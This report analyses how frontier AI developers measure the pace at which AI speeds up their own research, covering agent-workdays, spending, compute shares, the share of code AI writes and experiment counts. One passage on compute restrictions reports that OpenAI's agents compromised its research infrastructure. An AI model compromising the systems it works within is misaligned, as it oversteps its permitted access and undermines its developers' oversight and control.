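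One estimate of the return to research divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The compute needed for a given level of capability has fallen by about 3x a year, while headcount and experimental compute have each grown by about 3x a year, so the ratio is about 1.

To estimate how efficiency affects capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Tripling a model's training compute has added about 7 points, and they assume tripling efficiency does the same.

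They have almost no evidence on the middle step, so they calculate how large it would need to be. Each extra ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%, which compounds to roughly 3x over 7 points, enough to produce the next tripling of efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough comparison with Anthropic's figures. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported 4x output with AI. Over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, short of the 15% required. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

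The 9% is probably too high as an estimate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely an overestimate, and it describes only people's output. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share as labour's weight and σ equal to 1, a 4x gain in labour multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or 3% per point.

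But the 15% threshold is just as uncertain. Ho's best guess is that software efficiency improves 10x a year rather than 3x. At that rate, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below 9% but still above 3%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing faster than 3x a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

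The comparison also averages over more than a year, while the condition depends on how much the next ECI point adds. Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model have since estimated their productivity at 12x. Going from 4x to 12x would meet the 15% rate if the newer model were no more than about 7 points ahead of the one in the earlier poll. This increase shows how quickly the 9% can go out of date, but not that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because both productivity figures are self-reported and neither measures total research effort.

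Two of the authors wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the calibration was "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They consider the effect of model capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be real but short. Suppose training has two necessary parts and AI can only improve one of them. Once that part needs almost no compute, the other uses nearly all of it, and progress stalls for the same reason as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have a limit. If a piece of software uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short accelerations, especially where results are easy to check.

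### From a task speedup to M

To convert a task speedup into M, which here refers to algorithmic progress, a developer first needs to know the share of working time that the task took before AI. The table's assumptions are a 10x speedup on part of the work, no change in the rest, fixed compute, equal weights for compute and labour, and no duplicated effort.

| Share of old working time sped up 10x | Speed of researchers | M if σ = 0.5 | M if σ = 1 | M if σ = 2 |
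|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 3.6x | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 6.9x | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

For the researcher who codes half the time, a 10x speedup on coding gives an M of about 1.3 or 1.4 in every column, so the disputed elasticity hardly matters. It becomes important only when AI speeds up most of the job, and then the few percent of working time that AI doesn't speed up also matter a great deal.

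A developer should record the share of time researchers spend on each task before each major change in tools, because these shares get harder to reconstruct as people forget how they used to work. It should also publish the current shares and any change in the mix of projects. Otherwise readers can't tell whether researchers are doing the same work faster or producing much more of whatever has become easy to produce.

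The developer also has to report how much its compute for experiments grew. Suppose it tripled in the same year that the researcher's coding became 10 times faster. With σ = 1, research effort would be 2.3 times as high, but M would still be about 1.3, because the developer would have had the extra chips even without AI's help. If agents took up a fifth of the chips that would otherwise have run experiments, M would fall to 1.2.

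The weights and the duplication penalty are harder to measure. The best method would be to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and see how much progress they make, but this is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. An answer of 1.6x for doubling both would imply a λ of about 0.7, and the other two answers would show which input is scarcer. The answers would be guesses, but managers who already compete for people and chips should have some basis for them.

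Developers could much more easily publish the share of their research budget that goes to running AI for research, since they already keep accounts. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share for any developer.

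## Counting agent labour and the compute it uses

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported how many agents they run. OpenAI has also reported how long its agents run and what they would cost an outside customer.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. Until June, people had worked more total hours than agents. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. Its figures cover most, but not all, of the organisation's agent use.

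### Running hours

To calculate agent-workdays, a company adds up the hours each agent runs and divides the total by eight. So 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 agent-hours, or roughly one agent running round the clock for each researcher at work that day. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this is running time, not human-equivalent productivity. OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, a business essay by its finance chief, calls the same figure "agent-workdays of effort", which readers could easily take to mean the work of three extra colleagues.

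Waiting can inflate the total. An agent that watches a training run for 24 hours logs three agent-workdays, but a person doing the same job might check the run for five minutes every hour, or two hours in all. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it counts an agent's waiting time. Retries also add to the total, since an agent that succeeds on its third attempt logs the two failed attempts too. Subagents, which are agents that another agent launches to do part of a job, add to it as well. If an agent launches five subagents and waits for them, the company may log six agents' time.

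If faster chips let an agent write the same code in half the time, it logs fewer hours even though it has become more useful.

OpenAI's November figure is per calendar day, while the August figure was per human workday. Infobae reports that by October each researcher ran 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. If people work five days a week, the August figure of 3.1 per workday is about 2.2 per calendar day, so running time grew about 2.6x between mid-August and October. Dividing 5.7 by 3.1 without converting would give only 1.8x. The October figure is equivalent to about 8 agent-workdays per human workday.

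### Agents running at once

OpenAI also reports how many agents, including subagents, each researcher runs at the busiest moment of the day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers reached at least four and over 10% reached at least 16, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These peaks can be very short, so someone who runs 16 subagents for ten minutes and no others that day is in the top group but logs only 2.7 agent-hours. Averaged over 24 hours, 5.7 agent-workdays is about 1.9 agents per researcher.

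At the other extreme, the heaviest 1% of users across OpenAI regularly generated more than 60 agent-hours a day in June, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. That is equivalent to more than two and a half agents running around the clock.

Anthropic counts the agents working at a given moment rather than at each person's peak. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The count excludes any agents on other platforms.

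Thirty thousand agents running all day would log 90,000 agent-workdays. At OpenAI's October rate, nearly 16,000 researchers would be needed to run that many, far more than Anthropic has. Anthropic's staff may each run many more agents than OpenAI's researchers do, or the company may count agents that are open but idle. Another of its figures is some evidence for idle agents. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. If these came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. A busy coding agent usually acts more often than that, so many may have been waiting for tests or experiments to finish.

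One month's count doesn't show a trend either. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and that in early November its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of how fast it is progressing "in the coming weeks".

### Tokens and spending

Token counts don't rise while an agent waits, which makes them a better measure of activity than running hours. But an agent usually has to reread its earlier work at every step, so one long session can use many more tokens than several short ones that do the same work. Subagents that all read the same files also raise the count. And a better model might finish the same job with half the tokens.

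Spending is the number of tokens multiplied by their price. OpenAI uses the list prices it charges outside customers, which puts large and small models on one scale. These prices aren't its actual costs, and it can change them at any time. If OpenAI halved its prices and researchers doubled their token use, measured spending would stay the same. If researchers switched to a model that cost twice as much per token and used the same number of tokens, measured spending would double.

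OpenAI's chart shows that median daily spending stayed at about $150 from June into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. The programmer Simon Willison guessed that the climb began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the new model's price could explain some of the increase, but staff may also have used agents more because the model was more capable.

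Spending kept rising in the autumn. Between September and October, median daily spending per researcher went from $1,500 to $2,400 and the 90th percentile from $11,000 to $23,000, according to TechRadar. The median is a poor guide to the total when use is this uneven. In October, a tenth of researchers spent at least $23,000 a day and another 40% spent at least $2,400, so the average must have been above $3,200 even if everyone else spent nothing.

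From August to October, median spending rose 4x while running time rose about 2.6x. The difference could come from heavier use of expensive models, more tokens per hour, or a change in how use is spread across researchers. Someone who wanted to show rapid automation would choose the spending figure because it grew more.

Token spending also leaves out the compute that agents direct. An agent might use $50 of tokens to set up and launch a training run that costs $50,000, and only the $50 would appear in its token bill.

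### How much human work an agent-hour replaces

All these units lack an exchange rate between agent time and human time. Call it e, the hours of skilled human work that an average agent-hour replaces, with failed attempts counted as zero. If there are a agent-hours for every human hour, then:

total labour = 1 + e × a

The result is a multiple of the labour that people supply by themselves. The table shows the calculation for OpenAI's figures for August (a = 3.1) and October (a = 8, after the conversion to working days).

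| Human hours replaced per agent-hour (e) | Total labour, mid-August | Total labour, October |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.06x | 1.2x |
| 0.1 | 1.31x | 1.8x |
| 0.5 | 2.55x | 5x |
| 1 | 4.1x | 9x |

The same 3.1 agent-workdays could therefore mean that agents contribute very little or that they do most of the work. If compute is fixed, research effort also rises by less than labour does. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 1, 1.31x labour gives 1.14x effort, and 2.55x labour gives 1.6x effort.

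People also spend time instructing agents and checking their work. If this takes a fifth of each researcher's day, the August total at e = 0.1 falls from 1.31x to 1.11x.

The exchange rate, e, won't stay constant as usage grows. Researchers presumably give agents the most useful jobs first, so extra agent-hours tend to be worth less than earlier ones, though better models push the rate back up. If agent-hours doubled while e halved, OpenAI could report twice as many agent-workdays with no increase in effective labour.

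A developer could estimate e from a random sample of agent sessions. Someone who knows the work would judge how long each session's task would take by hand and whether the result was useful. OpenAI already estimates both human time and success for many tasks. In October, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Suppose an agent and its subagents run for six hours in total on each three-hour task. An average attempt then replaces 1.38 hours of human work, or 0.23 per agent-hour. If a person spends half an hour writing the request and checking the result, the net saving is 0.88 hours, and e falls to 0.15. The six-hour figure is invented for this example, but OpenAI should have the real number in its logs. Reviewers would also have to decide how to treat useful work that nobody would have done by hand, since it replaces no human hours.

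Another approach is to give people and agents the same problem. In an experiment Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*, two researchers closed 23% of a performance gap in a week. Nine agents then closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents used ten times as many hours and got about four times as far. This implies that e is above 0.1, and about 0.4 if progress was proportional to time. That assumption is doubtful because the last part of a gap is often the hardest to close.

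This problem had a clear score, so it probably suited agents better than most research does. In another July note, which proposes a new metric for agents' ability on optimisation problems, METR (2026) cautions that AI's contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that reporting is biased towards successes.

A third estimate comes from an OpenAI survey that asked research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's labour by about 1.67, and e would be about 0.08 at October's usage. Under the earlier equal-weights formula, the compute answer implies a labour gain of about 1.43x, which makes e about 0.05.

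But Infobae reports that in a different internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model. If such an engineer adds a full workday of labour, the agents must add more, so e must be above 0.125. The two polls are hard to reconcile unless an average team member is worth much more than a mid-career engineer. Both questions were hypothetical, so nobody had to give anything up.

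These estimates range from about 0.05 to 0.4. At October's usage, that means 1.4 to 4.2 times the labour of unaided researchers. A developer could narrow the range by randomly assigning different agent budgets to similar teams for a few weeks and recording how much staff time their projects take.

### How developers divide their compute

Developers can also report the share of their compute that goes to agents. Chan and colleagues suggest sorting the work with two automatic classifiers, one that labels jobs when staff submit them to a cluster and one that labels the logs of internal agents.

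*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a more detailed system. Each company would keep a database of all its workloads, recording the type of work, the user, the model, the kind of chip and the number of chip-hours. It would then publish shares based on that database. The company would have to weight the chip-hours, because a new chip does much more computing per hour than an old one. Without weights, moving agents to newer chips would make the agents' share appear to shrink.

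Even a perfect breakdown of compute use would leave some ambiguity. If a developer made its models twice as efficient to run, agents could do the same work with half the compute. A drop in sales could also raise the share of compute used by internal agents relative to customers, which could be mistaken for a rise in automation.

Outsiders have to rely mainly on total spending. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending is growing 3x a year, or about 1.2x every two months. The running time of OpenAI's agents grew much faster than that between August and October, so agents probably now use a larger share of its compute, unless each agent-hour needs far less compute than before.

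Estimates of the split within research are older or less complete. Epoch AI's 90/10 split for OpenAI is for 2024, before agents were heavily used. OpenAI reported in July that the coding agents' share had grown 100-fold. That share must have started at 1% or less, but it could now be anywhere from a tiny fraction to most of the total.

Developers guard this information closely because a compute breakdown would show competitors how much computing power a company has and how productively the company uses it. Many developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024.

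### Capital share

Capital share, or compute costs as a percentage of research spending, reveals less to competitors and is easier to calculate. Companies already need these numbers for budgets and taxes, and Chan and colleagues note that standard tax definitions of R&D could make them easier to compare. But other spending can easily obscure the effect of agents.

Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on research compute and $3 billion on staff, so its capital share is 67%. If it then increases its spending on agents from $100 million to $500 million, the capital share rises to just 68%. If it instead spends an extra $3 billion on a bigger training run, the share rises to 75% with no further automation. If it pays its researchers more because agents have made them more valuable, its capital share would fall.

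### Anthropic's one-week split

Compute allocation is one of the three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the sample week of 13 to 20 July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The share was about 12% within AI-driven research.

Safety work includes alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that when compute serves safety and capability equally, Anthropic counts it as capability, and therefore calls its figures conservative. If 10% of research compute served both purposes equally and Anthropic assigned half of that to safety, the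 6% safety share would become 11%.

Because AI-driven work is part of the total, the two safety shares also limit how much of that week's research compute it could have used. If it had used half, its 12% safety share would account for the entire 6% safety share of the total, leaving no safety compute in the rest of the company's research. Half is therefore about the maximum, allowing for rounding. If AI-driven work had used 20%, the safety share in the remaining research would have been 4.5%.

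The 6% doesn't measure safety's share of Anthropic's research effort. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than large training runs, so safety teams may do a larger share of the work than their share of compute suggests. A single week is also a short sample. If a training run that used 40% of research compute had ended just before that week and nothing had replaced it, the same safety work would have made up 10% of the total.

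### What happens when a developer restricts some of its compute

OpenAI's experience last summer shows how easily compute moves between uses. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts, fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions specific to Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

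In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed fell by another 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase made up for about 85% of the reduction, which is possible because the other models started with almost three times as much compute. By these numbers, the Astra-class share of the total fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

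Researchers also told OpenAI that they had found other uses for the chips. The replacement work may have been less valuable, since teams had presumably put their preferred experiments first, but chip allocations don't measure its value. The Astra figures had an unusual starting point because most of that model's compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements.

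A report covering only Astra would have shown a dramatic slowdown, even though OpenAI was doing almost as much reinforcement learning as before. So anyone who wants to slow capabilities research by restricting compute has to track where the freed chips go. Dean and Larsen propose that developers shift them to approved uses. In their illustration, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

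## Counting the code and experiments that AI produces

Agent-hours and tokens measure what a developer puts into research. Developers also count two things that researchers and agents produce, code and experiments. The best-known figure is the share of code that AI writes.

The share of code written by AI is the amount of AI-written code divided by the amount of all code, and a company can measure both in many ways. It could count characters, lines or pull requests, which are sets of edits that someone submits for review and then merges into the shared codebase. "AI-written" could mean that a programmer accepted a suggestion while typing, that an agent produced the whole pull request, or that AI wrote a draft and a person edited it. The total could cover all new code or only code that reaches production, and it may or may not include scripts that researchers run once and throw away.

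Suppose AI writes 900 of the 1,000 changes a company merges in a month, but 9,000 of the 15,000 lines. Its share is 90% of changes and 60% of lines. This can happen if staff give agents the small fixes and write the large features themselves, so that the average AI change is 10 lines and the average human change is 60.

The table applies other reasonable rules to the same month. It assumes that automatic tools produced 3,000 of the lines AI didn't write, and that 60 of the changes people wrote include a single line from AI. It also assumes 30,000 lines of throwaway scripts, of which AI wrote 29,000.

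| What the company counts | AI | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines | 9,000 | 15,000 | 60% |
| Merged lines, without files from automatic tools | 9,000 | 12,000 | 75% |
| Merged lines plus throwaway scripts | 38,000 | 45,000 | 84% |
| Changes that AI wrote | 900 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Changes with at least one AI line | 960 | 1,000 | 96% |

Anthropic uses the rule in the last row on the dashboard it offers business customers of its coding agent, Claude Code. A 500-line change with one line by Claude counts as a change made with Claude Code. The dashboard counts merged lines much more strictly. It matches each added line against Claude's recent sessions, mostly those from the previous 21 days, and skips very short lines and automatically generated files. It doesn't credit Claude with code that a programmer has altered by more than 20%. The dashboard also counts the lines that users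 accept, without subtracting any they delete later. If a programmer accepts 200 lines, discards them and accepts another 200, the total is 400, although only 200 can end up in the product.

A company can also count the engineers who use AI to write most of their code. For the first half of 2026, some teams at Meta aimed to have 65% of engineers using AI to write more than 75% of their committed code, according to Jacobs in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. If every engineer wrote the same amount and exactly 65% of them passed that mark, AI's share of the teams' code could be between about 49% and 91%.

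### Google's 25%, 50% and 75%

Google's figures go back further than most, but they are hard to compare with one another. In June 2024, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that 50% of code characters came from AI suggestions that programmers accepted and the rest were typed by hand, not counting pasted text. Four months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code (Fortune, 2024).

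AI use is very unlikely to have halved. The difference probably comes from whether pasted text is counted. In *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) calculated AI's share both ways for four weeks in March 2025, and it was 70.6% without pasted text and 28.7% with it. These numbers imply that AI wrote 29% of the characters, people typed 12%, and people pasted 59%. (The calculation ignores very large pastes.) The share without pasted text better shows how much typing AI replaces, while the share with it better shows where new code comes from. Without pasted text, AI's share rose from 50% to 71% in nine months.

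The share can also rise without a better model. Google increased it by 41% in relative terms by improving how it reused earlier suggestions, so that programmers saw more suggestions and accepted them more often.

In April 2026, *Cloud Next ‘26* (Pichai, 2026) put the share of new code that AI generates and engineers approve at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn, but gave no unit. The formula from 2024 suits suggestions that appear while someone types but works badly for an agent that writes whole files by itself, so Google has probably changed or extended it. Google hasn't shown that the figures of 25%, 50% and 75% measure the same quantity, so the steady growth they suggest may not be real.

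### Anthropic's 80% and its eightfold rise in volume

Anthropic defines its figure more clearly, as the share of lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. In May 2026 that share was more than 80%, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. The 80% is probably a little low, because the attribution system misses some of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools rather than people.

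The figure in the headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* is a broader measure, an estimate by Anthropic's leadership that includes scripts and experimental code. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code. From public statements and private conversations with staff, it estimated that AI wrote about half of merged lines, and close to 90% only if one-off scripts counted. The broad figure was therefore about 90% both times, while AI's share of merged lines rose from roughly half to more than 80%.

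Anthropic also measures code volume, and its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company also uses a 2021–2025 baseline, which probably makes only a modest difference. For example, if output in 2025 averaged twice the level of each earlier year, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and 8 times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level.

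The share and the volume are more informative together. If an engineer's daily output in 2024 was one unit, nearly all of it written without AI, then eight units with an 80% share means that Claude writes about 6.4 and everything else accounts for 1.6. Because 1.6 is more than the original one unit, these figures don't show that engineers write less code than they used to. Many surely do, since the 1.6 includes output from automatic tools and code by Claude that the system missed. The figures do show that most of Claude's code is additional. If the volume hadn't grown, the same 80% share would mean that Claude had replaced four fifths of the old code and added nothing.

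The value of the additional code is harder to establish, and programmers have long distrusted lines of code as a measure of output. Anthropic says the 8x figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Code quality has also changed over the period. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now.

Counting commits (saved sets of edits) instead of lines doesn't solve this. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, programmers and agents made about a billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026 they were making 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. Hardly anyone would say that the world is producing 14 times as much useful software, and agents may be saving their work in smaller pieces.

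A Google study by Tabachnyk and colleagues compared 36,000 programmers who started using a particular tool in 2024 with 18,000 who didn't. The tool edits code according to a short written instruction. Adopters submitted 17.5% more changes a month than the comparison predicted, but the active coding time per change, adjusted for size, didn't fall significantly. The extra changes therefore seem to have come from more time spent coding, not from finishing each change faster. The effect was largest in the first two months, which may reflect the novelty of the tool. The comparison also can't entirely rule out that programmers adopted the tool just as they started a busy stretch of coding.

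A more recent figure from Google is harder to interpret. Teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search used its Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. The 30% could refer to total errors, in which case errors per line fell by almost half, or to errors per line, in which case the total fell by only about 5%.

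More code also means more to review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain carried through to the firms' software output. With agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The firms weren't frontier AI developers, but Anthropic also reports that review is a bottleneck.

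### When the share approaches 100%

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said in January that AI wrote 100% of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). That share can't rise, so it would still be 100% if he now describes each function to the model and checks the result but in a year hands over whole projects.

Even before the share reaches its limit, it is hard to interpret, because the same increase can reflect very different changes in output. Suppose a team's engineers write 1,000 lines a month themselves and AI's share rises from 90% to 99%. If the engineers keep writing 1,000 lines, AI's output has grown from 9,000 lines to 99,000. If the team's total stays at 10,000 lines, AI has only taken over 900 lines that the engineers used to write, which might save them a few days of typing.

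Even if AI writes all of the code, research may speed up only a little, because coding is only part of the work (Amdahl's law). If coding took a fifth of a researcher's time, the maximum speedup would be 1.25x. Redwood Research guessed that AI writing 90% of the code at Anthropic would correspond to a productivity gain of less than 2x, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader objected that engineers are still responsible for what they merge, so a gain below 4x would imply that code quality had dropped a lot, though code can be well written and still add little value.

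The volume of code can still show a change once AI writes nearly all of it, but not whether the extra code is useful. Anthropic's code per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code rather than only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

### What counts as an experiment

Counting experiments measures research progress more directly than counting code, because developers rarely put a new method into a major model without testing it first. OpenAI tracks experiments per active experimenter, which is the number of experiments divided by the number of people who run them. In August 2026, this figure was the highest since tracking began in January 2025.

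Fortune (2026) described OpenAI's measure as experiments "per researcher", but it is experiments per active experimenter. If 50 of 100 researchers run 10 experiments each and the rest run none, there are 10 experiments per active experimenter and 5 per researcher. If agents then make experiments easy enough that another 30 people run 4 each, the total rises from 500 to 620 and the figure per researcher rises to 6.2, but the figure per active experimenter falls to about 7.8. OpenAI's measure can therefore fall because more people have started experimenting, and rise because occasional experimenters have stopped.

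OpenAI found that the increase in experiments per experimenter coincided with greater use of Codex, but its compute had grown too. If each experimenter has twice as many chips and runs twice as many experiments of the same size, the chips alone could explain the increase. Dividing the number of experiments by compute would correct for this, but would also make a team look less productive when it moved to larger and more informative experiments.

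August, when the record was set, was also unusual because the restrictions on Astra had led teams to run replacement experiments. Each replacement counts as much as the experiment it replaced, even if the team would have preferred the original.

Agents make it less clear what counts as one experiment. A researcher looking for the best learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training, might try three values, while an agent can easily try 40. Those 40 runs could count as one experiment or as 40. The company also has to decide whether to count runs that crash and short runs that only check whether the code works.

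With 1,000 chip-hours, a team can do ten runs of 100 chip-hours or a thousand runs of one, which is 100 times as many experiments from the same compute. Small runs can eliminate bad ideas with little compute, but they can understate the value of improvements that, like the Transformer, help more in larger runs. Good judgement can also reduce the count, since a team can skip an experiment when a model correctly predicts that the idea will fail.

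A more useful count would group all the runs that address the same question and leave out the ones that crashed. The developer could then report these groups by the scale of their runs, since a hundred tiny tests can't replace one near the scale of its main models. It could also record how many groups led to a change in the main training run. That number would be small and slow to collect, but agents couldn't raise it just by launching more runs.

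### Fewer requests for help

OpenAI researchers now start fewer threads per day in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help. They had no particular reason to push this number up or down, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. Attendance at office hours has also fallen.

This is indirect evidence that agents solve problems that used to take two people's time. It is more striking because experiments per experimenter were rising, and more experiments should normally mean more problems. If posts had halved while experiments doubled, for example, there would be a quarter as many posts per experiment.

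But a more reliable cluster, better documentation or fewer new hires could also reduce the number of posts, as could researchers messaging each other privately. An agent that confidently gives a wrong answer might prevent a post too, at least for a while. The time saved may also be modest. If there were 40 fewer posts a day, and each had taken half an hour from both the person asking and the person helping, OpenAI would save 40 hours a day, which is the working day of five people, or half a percent of the labour in an organisation of 1,000.

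Some of the lost conversations were useful in themselves. An Anthropic employee said that the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run, were a source of "mutual awareness". The employee said that Claude is faster, but that each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

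## What software engineering learned about measuring productivity

Software companies tried to measure programmers' productivity long before AI wrote code. They started by counting lines of code, which is easy but rewards longer programs. In 1982, managers on Apple's Lisa computer project asked engineers to report each week how many lines they had written. Bill Atkinson had just rewritten part of the graphics software, making it almost six times as fast and about 2,000 lines shorter, so he entered −2,000. The managers soon stopped asking him to report.

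The count also depends on the programming language. Suppose one team builds a payroll program in ten months with 10,000 lines of a low-level language, and another builds the same program in four months with 2,000 lines of a more compact one. The first team writes 1,000 lines a month and the second writes 500, so the slower team looks twice as productive.

In 1979, Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed measuring a program by what it does for its users. In his system of function points, an analyst lists the program's inputs, outputs, queries and stored files and gives each one a weight. In a common version, the average weights are 4 for an input, 5 for an output, 4 for a query and 10 for a file. A payroll program with 10 inputs, 8 outputs, 5 queries and 4 files has 140 function points in any programming language, so a team that builds it faster scores as more productive.

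Function points worked reasonably well for estimating the cost of business software. But trained people have to count them, and two analysts can disagree on the count. The count also leaves out most of the difficulty inside a program, so a new training algorithm that halved the cost of making a language model would add almost no function points.

### Delivery measures and SPACE

In the 2010s, the research group DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), which Google later bought, measured how well teams deliver changes rather than how much software they write. It originally used four measures: how often a team deploys changes, how long a change takes to reach deployment, what share of changes cause a failure, and how quickly the team recovers from one. A team that rushes out broken code improves on the first two and gets worse on the others. DORA found in its surveys that the best teams tended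 to be both fast and stable.

These measures have held up better than the earlier ones, but they don't measure the value of what a team delivers. A team could release forty changes a day without a failure and still build features nobody wants. *DORA Really Needs Some SPACE*, a newsletter essay, adds that they don't show whether the staff will still be there in a year.

Nicole Forsgren, one of DORA's founders, then worked on a broader framework with Storey and other colleagues. *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021) argued that no single number can capture productivity. SPACE stands for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Forsgren and her colleagues recommend choosing measures that can conflict with each other. For example, a reviewer can approve more changes by not reading them, so a company that counts reviews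 should also ask colleagues how useful those reviews are.

GitHub's *Measuring enterprise developer productivity* (2021) advises companies to use at least three of the five SPACE dimensions. The few measures they choose should also cover individuals, teams and whole systems, according to InfoQ (2021). But SPACE doesn't specify which measures to use or how to weigh them. Two companies could both follow it and have no measures in common, and neither would have a rule for deciding whether productivity had risen if activity went up and satisfaction went down.

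### The dispute over McKinsey's method

In August 2023, the consultancy McKinsey published *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*. The article added McKinsey's own measures to DORA and SPACE, including an analysis of individual contributions and the share of time engineers spend on coding and testing rather than on meetings, integration and deployment. McKinsey said nearly 20 companies had used the approach and reported improvements such as 20–30% fewer defects found by customers. It didn't compare them with similar companies that hadn't used the approach.

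Kent Beck, who created the extreme programming method of software development, and Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, replied two weeks later. They divided software work into effort, output, outcome and impact. If a team spends a month (effort) building a new checkout page (output), more customers may complete their purchases (outcome) and the company may earn more (impact). They objected that McKinsey's additions measured little besides effort and output, which are the easiest to count and for staff to inflate. For example, an hour of coding on a bad project scores better on McKinsey's time measure than an hour-long meeting that stops the project.

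Beck also said that staff surveys at Facebook were useful until the company turned the answers into scores and the scores began to appear in performance reviews. Managers then bargained with their staff for better scores, and directors cut teams that scored badly.

Beck and Orosz still wanted engineering teams to be accountable, as sales teams are, but for results such as delivering something useful to customers every week. But outcomes and impact often arrive late and have many causes. An executive who has to assign engineers this month may have little information beyond effort and output, so McKinsey was responding to a real need even if its measures were poor.

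### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active programmers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

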